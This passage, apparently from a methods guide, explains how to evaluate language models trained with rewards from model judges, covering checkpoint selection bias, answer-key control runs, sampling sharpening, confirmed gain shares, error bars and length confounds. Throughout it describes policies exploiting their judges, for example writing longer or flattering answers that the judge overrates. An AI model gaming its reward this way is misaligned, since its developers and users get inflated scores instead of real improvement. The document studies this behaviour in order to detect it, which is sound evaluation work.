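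A longer run usually has more checkpoints, so this bias favours longer training. In the example, the best of 20 checkpoints from the whole run would score about 2.4 points higher than the best of 5 early ones, although nothing had improved. Checkpoints of a real run answer the same questions in similar ways, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it still favours longer training. Verma describes a checkpoint of a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

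In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of checkpoint can decide the result of a comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android apps, with rewards from either a program that checked the phone's state or one of three language-model judges. Two of the judges, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, were equally accurate overall (88.8%). But when GPT-5.2 called an attempt a success, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. If rewarding failed attempts is the most harmful kind of judging error, GPT-5.2 should train the better policy.

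When each policy was measured at its best checkpoint, the one trained with GPT-5.2 did better than the one trained with Qwen. It completed 42.6% of the easy tasks against 39.9%, a lead of 2.7 points, and 27.9% of the full set of 116 tasks against 26.4%, a lead of 1.5 points. But at the final checkpoint, step 300, both policies completed 25.9% of the full set.

The team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose the best one using the same kind of test scores they reported. On the full set, this selection added 2 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.5 for Qwen. Each checkpoint made 348 attempts, so a lead of 1.5 points is only about five successes. The team repeated the evaluation with three seeds, but the computing time they report implies a single training run per reward. They call the result suggestive, which seems fair. Their larger differences held with or without this selection, with the policy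 trained with the checking program reaching 36.8% and the one trained with GPT-5-mini reaching 30.2% in both cases.

The remedy is to specify the checkpoint, or a window of steps to average over, before the run starts. Developers who want to report the best checkpoint should pick it on one set of questions and score it on another. Zavidnyi and colleagues reported both a checkpoint chosen on validation data and the final one, and the reversal appeared in all 18 of their main runs with either checkpoint.

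A comparison over a window of steps still applies only to those steps. Wang measured how much policies fooled each judge over steps 101 to 150, and two 3-billion-parameter judges, from the Llama and Qwen families, looked about equal there. But the Llama judge had been harder to fool early in the run, and its errors kept growing afterwards. A fixed final step also doesn't identify the best model to keep. In one set of experiments in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), the last checkpoint was the best in only 2 of 12 cases.

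### The control run

An evaluator who does all this may find that the proxy score rose while accuracy stayed flat. The judge may have rewarded the wrong things, or the policy may have been too small, or the run too short, to learn from any reward. A control run with the same starting model, prompts, recipe and length, but with rewards from an answer key, helps separate these explanations. If the control improves and the judge-rewarded run does not, the judge's reward is the likely cause. If neither improves, the evaluator cannot attribute the flat accuracy to the judge.

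One way to run this control for open-ended tasks such as essays is to substitute a task that has an answer key and hide the key from the judge. The judge then has to decide how convincing an answer is, much as it would with an essay.

A control can also show that a faulty reward did little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of unit tests as rewards for training small models to write programs. One set had about three tests per task and accepted many wrong programs, while the other had about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version for 400 steps with five seeds, and decided in advance to count a gap of less than 1.5 points as no meaningful loss.

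The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the policy trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the policy from the comparison runs, with an upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. Without the comparison runs, the inflated reward would have looked more harmful than it was. The weak tests seem mainly to have accepted errors that the models were already making, and the rate of those errors did not grow during training.

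### Wang's experiment

Wang applied the control to language-model judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems with greedy decoding. Wang used eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained 12 policy–judge pairings with two to four seeds each.

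The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the solution was right. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps with a constant learning rate and no KL penalty. The table gives the results for three of the judges and the control at step 150.

| Reward | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Judge acceptance, start → step 150 |
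|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.32 | none |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
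| Answer key | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.65 | none |

The judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. Across all 12 pairings, the largest gain in mean accuracy was 0.037, which was the highest of 20 to 25 evaluations and so probably owes something to luck. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when models trained on their own judgements, with acceptance rising from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at 0.20.

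The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Length did not seem to explain the judges' mistakes, since the wrong answers they accepted were usually shorter than the ones they rejected.

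For the control, Wang trained two seeds of each policy with the answer key as the reward and tested them on 500 problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval [0.013, 0.096]). The smaller policy's rose by 0.022, but the interval [−0.015, 0.059] includes zero. Wang attributes the flat accuracy to the judge's reward only for the larger policy, because the smaller one did not detectably learn within 150 steps even with a correct reward.

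In the table, the smaller policy fell to 0.09 under the weakest judge shown, while its control ended at 0.32, so the judge's reward probably caused the damage. For the larger policy, the evidence against the 7-billion-parameter judge is much weaker than the evidence against the smallest judge. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge ended at 0.61 and the control at 0.65, a difference of about eight problems out of 200. A gain clearly above zero in the control but not in the judged run does not prove that the two gains differ. The intervals also reflect variation between problems, and two seeds give little information about variation between runs.

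### Sampling sharpening

Wang also checked the answers that the policies wrote during training against the key. Their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which seemed to contradict the flat accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose from 0.51 to a peak of 0.74. The answer key supplied no reward in these runs, so an evaluator could easily have taken these gains as good evidence of learning.

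The training answers came from sampling at temperature 1, but the held-out accuracy came from greedy decoding. Sampled accuracy can rise without greedy accuracy changing if the policy gives its most common answers more often, which researchers call sharpening.

In an invented example with two problems, the policy chooses each answer in a single step. On problem A, it gives the correct answer 50% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. On problem B, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 10% of the time. Average accuracy across the two problems is 30% with sampling. Greedy decoding picks the most likely answer, which is right on A and wrong on B, so its accuracy is 50%.

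Now suppose that training raises the probability of the most common answer to 90% on both problems and leaves that of the correct answer to B at 2%. Sampled accuracy rises to 46%, while greedy accuracy stays at 50%. The policy makes fewer random slips on the problem it could already solve, but it still cannot solve B.

To test for this, an evaluator can follow Wang's procedure:

1. On the same held-out problems, generate one greedy answer and several temperature-1 answers from both the starting model and the later checkpoint. Wang used four samples per problem.
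2. Calculate the change in greedy accuracy and in temperature-1 accuracy, and resample the problems to get an interval for each.
3. Call the change sharpening if the temperature-1 interval lies above zero and the greedy interval lies wholly below the temperature-1 gain. Call it learning if the greedy interval lies above zero. Both can be true.

At step 50, the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had gained 0.23 in temperature-1 accuracy (interval [0.19, 0.27]) and 0.035 in greedy accuracy (interval [−0.024, 0.094]). Its temperature-1 accuracy was then about 0.57, almost level with the starting model's greedy accuracy of 0.58. Wang found sharpening in all four rising pairings tested at that step.

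The result does not rule out some learning, because sampled accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on problems that the larger policy's greedy decoding got wrong. Sharpening is not a sign of judge exploitation either, because the control runs also showed it at step 50. By step 150, the larger policy's control met the criteria for both sharpening and learning.

Wang's check also shows why both checkpoints need to be tested in the same session. When Wang measured the starting models again, their greedy accuracy was 0.31 and 0.58 instead of 0.33 and 0.61, and Wang did not find out why. Differences of that size are large enough to obscure most of the gains in the experiment.

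Sharpening can still be useful to people who sample from the model. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that two policies can give identical greedy answers while putting very different amounts of probability on wrong ones. Only sampled accuracy measures that difference, so evaluators should report both sampled and greedy accuracy and give more weight to whichever matches how people will use the model.

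### Which judges the policies fooled most

Wang's main question was what determines how quickly and how far a policy exploits its judge. To measure how far, Wang first set a threshold for each judge so that it accepted 80% of the correct answers from the starting policy. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers that passed the threshold at the start and F is the share later on, the depth of exploitation is

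(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

For the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share rose from 0.16 to about 0.47, which is a depth of about 0.37. Against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the same policy reached a depth of 0.98.

The best-supported predictor of depth was the judge's AUC before training, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, AUC's Spearman rank correlation with depth was −0.69 (interval [−0.94, −0.14]), so policies tended to exploit better judges less. Judge size predicted depth poorly across model families. The smaller policy reached depths of 0.37 against Qwen's 7-billion-parameter judge, 0.67 against Llama's 8-billion one and 0.85 against OLMo's 7-billion one.

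A rival theory holds that the gap in ability between judge and policy matters most. If so, in a comparison chosen in advance, the pairing with the larger gap should have taken at least as long as the other to reach a given level of exploitation, but it got there 3.5 times as fast. Still, 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of AUC from that of the gap.

Measuring AUC on the starting policy's answers takes few resources and could reveal a problem with the judge before a long run. It cannot show that a judge will hold up during training, though, since Liu and colleagues' two reasoning judges looked almost equally accurate beforehand and still failed in different ways. Wang's interval is too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies.

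All of these runs used one maths task, policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, a few seeds and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning first. A larger policy might learn more from the same judges, or exploit them in ways that these small policies did not.

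## Reading one table of benchmark changes: a worked case

Developers often publish results for only the starting and final checkpoints of a run, with a table showing how each benchmark changed. *How2Everything* (Yapei Chang and colleagues, February 2026) has a useful table to practise on. The main reward came from a learned judge. The team also ran 12 benchmarks unrelated to the trained task and had two outside judges grade the answers on that task.

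### The task, the judge and the rewards

The policies learned to write step-by-step instructions, such as how to glaze nuts in a slow cooker. The team extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages on 14 topics and set aside 7,000 of them as a benchmark, How2Bench. For each procedure, the model receives a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and must write exactly that many one-sentence steps. The judge also sees the original procedure and looks for critical failures, which are faults that would prevent a reader from reaching the goal. For example, one model explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but did not mention that the co-owners have 30 days to respond. The benchmark score is the percentage of procedures in which the judge finds no critical failure.

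Three people labelled 200 procedures, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority 83.0% of the time. To get a cheaper judge, the team trained How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the human majority 80.5% of the time. The human labellers agreed with one another 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, so How2Judge was somewhat less reliable than a person.

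The team then trained three models with GRPO for 1,000 steps. Each batch had four prompts and eight answers per prompt. At one batch per step, that makes 32,000 answers, about as many as Khatri and colleagues generated in 42 steps. Each answer's reward was the sum of three parts:

- **Judge:** 1 if How2Judge found no critical failure, otherwise 0.
- **Format:** 1 if a program found the right number of steps, numbered in order, otherwise 0.
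- **Length:** 1 if the answer's length was within 20% of the original procedure's, and less outside that range.

Outside the range, the length reward is exp(−5(|r − 1| − 0.2)/0.8), where r is the answer's length divided by the original's. An answer 1.5 times as long as the original gets a length reward of only 0.15, so it loses almost as much reward as a pass from the judge adds.

### What the table shows

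The table below summarizes the results. The 12 other benchmarks cover knowledge, chat, maths, programming and logic. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions of a maths competition, Omega is another maths benchmark, and HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench test programming.

| Change in points after 1,000 steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| How2Bench, graded by How2Judge | +13.23 | +10.10 | +10.59 |
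| Mean of the 12 other benchmarks | +0.52 | +0.06 | +1.05 |
| Largest rise among the 12 | HumanEval+, +3.48 | AIME25, +2.19 | AIME25, +5.42 |
| Largest fall among the 12 | Omega, −2.80 | AIME24, −2.09 | LiveCodeBench, −2.45 |
| Up / down / unchanged | 5 / 6 / 1 | 6 / 5 / 1 | 8 / 4 / 0 |

The nearly flat averages suggest that training did little damage to the models' other abilities. They provide almost no evidence about whether the gain on How2Bench reflects better instructions. A policy could learn to write instructions that How2Judge overrates and still solve maths problems as well as before, and the table would look the same. Checking whether the instructions improved requires other measures of their quality.

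An average can also hide changes that matter. Olmo's mean of +1.05 comes entirely from AIME24, AIME25 and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its scores on the other nine benchmarks fell by 0.1 points on average, and its scores on all three programming benchmarks fell. Scores on the judge-graded AlpacaEval rose for all three models, but leaving it out changes the means only slightly, to +0.30, +0.04 and +1.01.

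### How much of the gain outside judges confirm

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the How2Bench answers. Dividing the gain under an outside judge by the gain under the training judge gives what might be called the confirmed share. For Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5 as the outside judge, it is 9.15/13.23, or 69%.

| Judge | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| How2Judge | 30.29 → 43.52 | 38.52 → 48.62 | 27.30 → 37.89 |
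| GPT-5 | 27.13 → 36.28 | 32.63 → 41.39 | 20.63 → 31.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.66 → 24.83 | 20.10 → 28.13 | 13.53 → 20.30 |
| Share confirmed by GPT-5 | 69% | 87% | 105% |
| Share confirmed by Gemini | 69% | 80% | 64% |

Every outside judge recorded a substantial gain for every model, which is much better evidence of real improvement than the flat averages. But the scores themselves differ a great deal between judges, and one share is above 100%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that explains both. If θ is the true share of good answers, q₁ is the probability that the judge passes a good answer and q₀ is the probability that it fails a bad one, then on average

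score = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)·θ + (1 − q₀)

A strict judge passes fewer answers of both kinds, so its scores are lower throughout. If its error rates stay the same during training, the last term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one checkpoint's score from the other's:

change in score = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) · change in θ

The factor in brackets, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Judges with different J record different gains from the same improvement, so the confirmed share of a completely real gain is the outside judge's J divided by the training judge's J. This share is above 100% whenever the outside judge is better at telling good answers from bad.

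On the 200 human-labeled procedures, How2Judge passed 81.4% of the good ones and failed 79.6% of the bad ones, for a J of 0.61. GPT-5 passed 82.4% of the good ones and failed 83.7% of the bad ones, for a J of 0.66. The ratio of the two J values implies that, if a gain is completely real, GPT-5 should measure roughly 108% of the gain How2Judge measures. Olmo's 105% is close to that, while Qwen3-4B's 69% is well short.

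One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B learned to write bad procedures that How2Judge passes. If GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, the formula puts the true share of good answers at about 16% before training and 30% after. How2Judge's scores would then imply that the share of bad procedures it passed rose from about 20% to 27%. In that case, about 8.4 of the 13.2 points would be real improvement and 4.8 would be judge exploitation.

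This estimate is fragile because it rests on 200 labels and assumes that GPT-5's errors did not change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can vary between the models it grades. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Assuming the same error rates for both models could even reverse which one appeared better. A more reliable estimate for How2Bench would require human labels for answers from both checkpoints.

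GPT-5 is also a weak outside judge here because How2Judge learned from its verdicts and may have inherited its errors. Gemini's shares, 64% to 80%, are more informative, though the same answers can still fool judges from different companies, as Liu and colleagues found with their Llama policy.

The team also reports each gain as a percentage of the starting score, which is misleading when comparing judges. Qwen3-4B's score rose 44% under How2Judge and 59% under Gemini, but the Gemini percentage is larger only because the starting score was much lower. The gain in points was smaller under Gemini (9.17). The last term of the formula cancels when one score is subtracted from another but not when one is divided by another, so confirmed shares should use points.

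### How far scores move by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions it could have asked, so its score has a sampling error. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. At a score of 50%, this is 9.1 points for 30 questions, 3.9 for 164, 2.4 for 448 and 0.6 for 7,000.

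With 7,000 procedures, the change on How2Bench has a standard error of at most about 0.8 points, so sampling error can't explain gains of 10 points or more. The confirmed shares are less precise because both gains in the ratio are uncertain. The standard error is up to 7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B's 69% under GPT-5 and up to 10 for Olmo's 105%, so Qwen3-4B's share is clearly below 100%, but Olmo's might not be above it.

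AIME has only 30 questions per edition. With one answer to each, a single question is worth 3.3 points, so a small rise may be one lucky answer. The AIME scores in *How2Everything* move in much finer steps, about 0.1 points, which fits 32 answers to each question. That averages out much of the luck in the answers, but there are still only 30 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of error, and Miller shows how they combine. With K answers per question,

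standard error = √((V + W/K)/n)

where V is the variance in difficulty between questions and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. If the chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The standard error for 30 questions is then 9.1 points with one answer each and 5.4 with 32, and no number of extra answers can bring it below 5.3.

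Which error matters depends on the claim. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores for fixed checkpoints on AIME 2024, with 32 answers per question and three random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points, so the difference between two checkpoints would have a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.7 points. Olmo's gain of 5.42 points on AIME25 is well beyond that, which suggests that it improved on those 30 questions, but it is harder to say whether it improved at competition maths in general.

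The test settings are another reason for caution. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a score of 64.6% on AIME25 for the same untrained Olmo model that scores 38.5% in the *How2Everything* table. A lower token limit in the *How2Everything* tests could cause this gap. If so, the gain could come partly from shorter reasoning, as with Zavidnyi and colleagues' model.

Comparing the two checkpoints question by question makes the result more precise, because both find many of the same questions hard. If A and B are the two checkpoints and ρ is the correlation between their scores on individual questions, Miller's formula for the standard error of the change is

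√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B)

On GPQA's 448 questions, the standard error of the change is 3.3 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing, 2.4 if ρ is 0.5 and 1.5 if ρ is 0.8. Accounting for the pairing requires the result for every question, so developers should publish those along with the averages. Sometimes the number of questions is enough to interpret a change, as with the 0.23-point drop of both Qwen models on GPQA, which is a single question.

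Scores on small benchmarks usually vary most between repeated tests of the same model. *Jais 3* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of 3.1 points for a benchmark of 100 questions, compared with 0.2 or less for several large ones. Other factors matter too. In *Olmo 3*, the standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, 1.24 on AlpacaEval and only 0.29 on LiveCodeBench, where each score averaged ten answers per problem. Given these figures, Olmo's fall of 2.45 points on LiveCodeBench is much harder to attribute to chance than Qwen3-4B's rise of 2.95 on AlpacaEval.

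### Thirty-six chances of a false alarm

The table lists 36 changes on other benchmarks, 12 for each of the three models. Scores rose in 19 cases, fell in 15 and stayed the same in two. That is close to what chance would produce, since 34 tosses of a fair coin give at least 19 heads about 30% of the time.

An evaluator might still pick out the largest changes and test each one at the usual 5% significance level. Even if training had no effect on any of these benchmarks, 36 such tests would give 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. About half would be rises, so the evaluator could easily report a benefit for programming or a loss in logic when neither had happened.

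Tests that share models or questions are not independent, which changes these odds. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six tests gave a false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4%. In real data on six models, 5 of 15 differences looked significant before correction and 3 afterwards.

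Even large benchmarks need such corrections. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

For the 36 changes in *How2Everything*, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.14%, so a change has to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero instead of 2. Olmo's gain of 5.07 points on MMLU-Pro is well beyond that, since the gain's standard error is at most 0.64 points if the team used all 12,032 questions. Olmo's fall on LiveCodeBench is about six times the variation expected from repeated testing, so Olmo probably got slightly worse at those problems, although its average across the 12 benchmarks rose.

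A fall that is not statistically significant can still reflect real damage, since a small or noisy benchmark can miss a loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, in which the evaluator decides beforehand how large a change would matter and then checks whether the data rule out a change that large.

A rough version is possible with the published averages. Treating the 12 benchmarks as a random sample of other tasks gives these 95% intervals for the mean change:

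- Qwen3-4B: −0.7 to +1.8 points
- Qwen3-8B: −0.7 to +0.8 points
- Olmo-3-7B-Think: −0.6 to +2.7 points

An evaluator who had decided to accept an average loss of up to one point could conclude that all three models met that standard, but one who would accept only half a point could not. The intervals are probably too narrow, because five of the 12 benchmarks test maths and three test programming. They also leave out the variation between training runs, which cannot be estimated from one run per model.

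### When longer answers raise the score

Length is a common confound in comparisons like this one because it can change during training and raise a judge's score even if the content gets no better. When the team rewrote procedures in wordier language without meaning to add information, the scores could rise.

In preliminary runs, the team trained both Qwen models without the length reward. How2Judge's scores rose much further, but so did the length of the answers.

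| Model and reward | How2Bench score | Answer length ÷ original length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with length reward | 43.52 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, without it | 54.41 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, with length reward | 48.62 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, without it | 67.00 | 1.53 |

Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B almost matched GPT-5's score of 67.99 on this benchmark, which would be remarkable for an 8-billion-parameter model after such a short run. In its announcement of *How2Everything*, the Allen Institute for AI described the effect as models learning to game the judge.

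The team's other data can be used to estimate how much of the difference length could explain. Across seven models, among procedures on the same topic with the same numbers of steps and resources, each additional percentage point of length relative to the original was associated with 1.015 times the odds of passing. Qwen3-8B's answers grew by 53 points, and 1.015⁵³ is about 2.2. Multiplying the odds at 48.62% by 2.2 gives a predicted score of 67.6%; the actual score was 67.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation predicts 55.7%, and the actual score was 54.4%. The usual relationship between length and passing is therefore enough to explain the whole difference.

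The extra points may still reflect real improvement, because How2Judge counts a missing temperature or cooking time as a critical failure, and a longer step has more room for such details. Only How2Judge graded the runs without the length reward, so the confirmed share for those runs is unknown. If outside judges had given similar scores with and without the length reward, exploitation would be the more likely explanation.

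The length reward does not fully remove the problem, because answers up to 20% longer than the original still earn full credit. In a separate evaluation, Qwen3-4B wrote about 90 tokens per answer before training and 98 after training with the length reward. By the same calculation, that increase could account for nearly 3 of the 13 points it gained. An evaluator should therefore report answer length at every checkpoint, even when the reward controls it.

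### Format and memorisation

The models might also have gained by learning the expected layout. To test this, the team applied the same recipe, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, to checkpoints from different stages of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. Supervised training added 3.4 to 5.4 points at every stage. Reinforcement learning added only 3.6 points to the checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining but 20.3 to the one at the end. If the gain had come mainly from learning the layout, the early checkpoint should have been able to make much of the same gain.

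This is good evidence that the gain depends on what the model already knows. It is weaker evidence against judge exploitation, because How2Judge graded these runs too, and a more capable model may also be better at finding the judge's weaknesses.

A second test was more ambiguous. The team trained Qwen3-8B on procedures from one topic and tested it on all 14, reasoning that a gain from layout should transfer to every topic. Training only on science, maths and technology raised the overall score by 9.41 points, almost as much as the 10.10 from training on all topics, while training only on food and dining raised it by 5.55. The science-trained policy gained 14.94 points on crime and law but only 8.42 on its own topic. It may have learned to write complete and specific instructions on any subject, or just a style that How2Judge overrates across subjects.

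Memorisation is another possible explanation, since the procedures come from web pages that the models may have seen in pretraining. The team trained Olmo 3 7B and 32B on a further 10 billion tokens, in which chosen pages appeared 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times. Both models learned the repeated pages very closely. But on procedures from those pages, the 7B model's score rose only from 14.0% with no exposure to 17.3% with one, and was 16.5% with ten. The 32B model's score rose from 33.3% with no exposure to a peak of 39.4% with three, and was 37.9% with ten.

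Memorisation therefore helps somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 10 points or more during reinforcement learning. The starting and final checkpoints share the same pretraining data, so any advantage from memorised pages should largely cancel out. The team also removed benchmark procedures that closely resembled the reinforcement-learning data.

### What could have happened between the two checkpoints

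Even if a gain is entirely real, a table with only a starting and a final checkpoint cannot show whether training went on too long. On Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, a policy whose true quality peaked at step 500 would keep only 61% of its peak gain at step 1,000, the same gain it had at about step 130. Good outside judges would still confirm an improvement over the starting checkpoint, although the last 500 steps had made the policy worse. To detect this decline, an evaluator needs scores from several training lengths.

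## Reading many benchmarks at several training lengths

An evaluator who has scores from several checkpoints can arrange them in a grid, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each checkpoint. The training judge's scores go in the top row. The other benchmarks follow, from those whose scoring most resembles the training judge's down to answer-checked benchmarks far from the trained task. The evaluator then checks which rows rose between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.

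### An invented example

The scores below are invented. The control run used the same recipe but took its reward from an answer key.

| Benchmark | Step 0 | Step 400 | Step 1,200 | Change, 0–400 | Change, 400–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge, held-out prompts | 50 | 62 | 74 | +12 | +12 |
| Outside judge, same answers | 50 | 58 | 55 | +8 | −3 |
| Another judge-graded chat benchmark | 40 | 45 | 49 | +5 | +4 |
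| Answer-checked, near the trained task | 60 | 63 | 60 | +3 | −3 |
| Control run on that same benchmark | 60 | 63 | 65 | +3 | +2 |
| Answer-checked, far from the trained task | 70 | 70 | 69 | 0 | −1 |

Up to step 400, the confirmed share is 8/12, or 67%. The score on the near benchmark rises as much as it does in the control run. The policy is probably getting better at the trained task, and its other abilities seem intact because its score on the far benchmark is flat.

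After step 400, the training judge's score rises by another 12 points, but the outside judge's score falls. The policy also drops 5 points behind the control on the near benchmark. The control was still improving, so the extra 800 steps could have helped, and the judge's reward is the likely reason they did not. The score on the other chat benchmark rises throughout, probably because its judge shares some of the training judge's errors.

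If the table had only the first and last columns, the near benchmark would appear unchanged and the confirmed share would be 5/24, or 21%. An evaluator might conclude that the run had achieved almost nothing, when it had produced a better policy by step 400 and then made it worse. Even with three columns, the evaluator cannot locate the peak, which could be well before or after step 400.

A chance error in one checkpoint's score distorts the measured change in the intervals on both sides of it. If the step-400 score is 2 points too high by luck, the gain before it looks 2 points too large and the change after it 2 points too low, which can create a false rise and fall. Retesting the middle checkpoint helps, as does averaging its score with those of its neighbours.

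The gap from the control at step 1,200 avoids this problem because it does not depend on the step-400 score. At 5 points, it is also larger than the policy's 3-point fall. If the near benchmark has 500 questions and the scores being compared have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error of either comparison is about 2.2 points. The gap is then 2.3 standard errors, while the fall is only 1.4.

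The intervals also differ in length. The training judge's score rose by 12 points in each, or 3 points per 100 steps before step 400 and 1.5 afterwards. Confirmed shares don't need to be adjusted for length, because the two gains in each share come from the same steps.

### Filling in the grid

The top row should come from a fixed set of held-out prompts that the training judge grades at every checkpoint. The training reward curve is a poor substitute because the tasks or the reward can change during a run. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model on four kinds of agent task, the sampler kept choosing harder tasks in three of them, so the training reward could stay flat while the policy improved. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), which trained models on machine-learning engineering, one run switched to a different reward after its easy stage, so its reward levels before and after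 the switch are not comparable.

An evaluator also cannot safely copy the training lengths from someone else's run. *BuggyMLE* compared three training curricula, and the held-out score eventually fell in all of them, but at very different points. Training only on easy tasks stopped helping after about step 150, and training only on hard tasks stopped helping after about step 400. In the run that moved through all difficulties, the score began to fall 72 steps into the hard stage.

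When the rows use different units, a confirmed share is meaningless, but the evaluator can still compare how much one score rises for each point gained on another. *MEND* (2026), for example, trained an image generator to raise its PickScore, a learned estimate of which images people prefer, and tracked other learned scorers that were not used as rewards, including HPSv3.

| Score | Start | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates |
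|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (the reward) | 20.62 | 23.15 | 23.47 | 23.78 |
| HPSv3 | −6.58 | 2.93 | 3.02 | 3.34 |
| ImageReward | −0.49 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Diversity of the images | 0.568 | 0.271 | 0.252 | 0.238 |

HPSv3 rose by 3.8 points for each point gained in PickScore over the first 50 updates, but by only 0.65 over the next 150. The later gains in PickScore therefore came with much less improvement on another scorer, although diversity was the only score in the table that fell. When the team instead rewarded a predictor of how attractive an image looks, its score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other scorer's collapsed. All of these scorers are learned, so even the milder PickScore result lacks the independent check that an answer key would give.

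A large grid also increases the risk of false alarms, since 15 benchmarks and 10 intervals give 150 changes. A change that appears in several related benchmarks, or continues over several intervals, deserves more weight than the largest single change.

### Common patterns

Most grids show some mixture of the following patterns, and the pattern can change from one interval to the next.

| Pattern | What moves | What it suggests |
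|---|---|---|
| Broad rise | All rows rise, including far answer-checked benchmarks | Real and fairly general improvement |
| Narrow rise, confirmed from outside | The training judge, outside judge and near answer-checked benchmark rise; far benchmarks stay flat | Real improvement on the trained task |
| Narrow rise, unconfirmed | Only the training judge's score rises | Exploitation of errors peculiar to that judge |
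| Rise on judge-graded benchmarks only | Several judges' scores rise; answer-checked benchmarks stay flat or fall | Exploitation of errors that judges share, or a real gain in something no answer key measures |
| Rise then fall | The outside judge's score and the near benchmark rise and later fall, while the training judge's score keeps rising | Over-optimisation |

A rise on judge-graded benchmarks only is the hardest pattern to interpret, because it could come from a policy that has learned to write clearer and friendlier advice or from one that has learned to flatter judges. Adding more judges will not distinguish these two cases, so the evaluator needs human readers or a checkable task close to the trained one. A narrow rise that an outside judge does not confirm is easier to interpret. If that judge grades the same answers for the same qualities, its scores should reflect at least part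 of a real gain.

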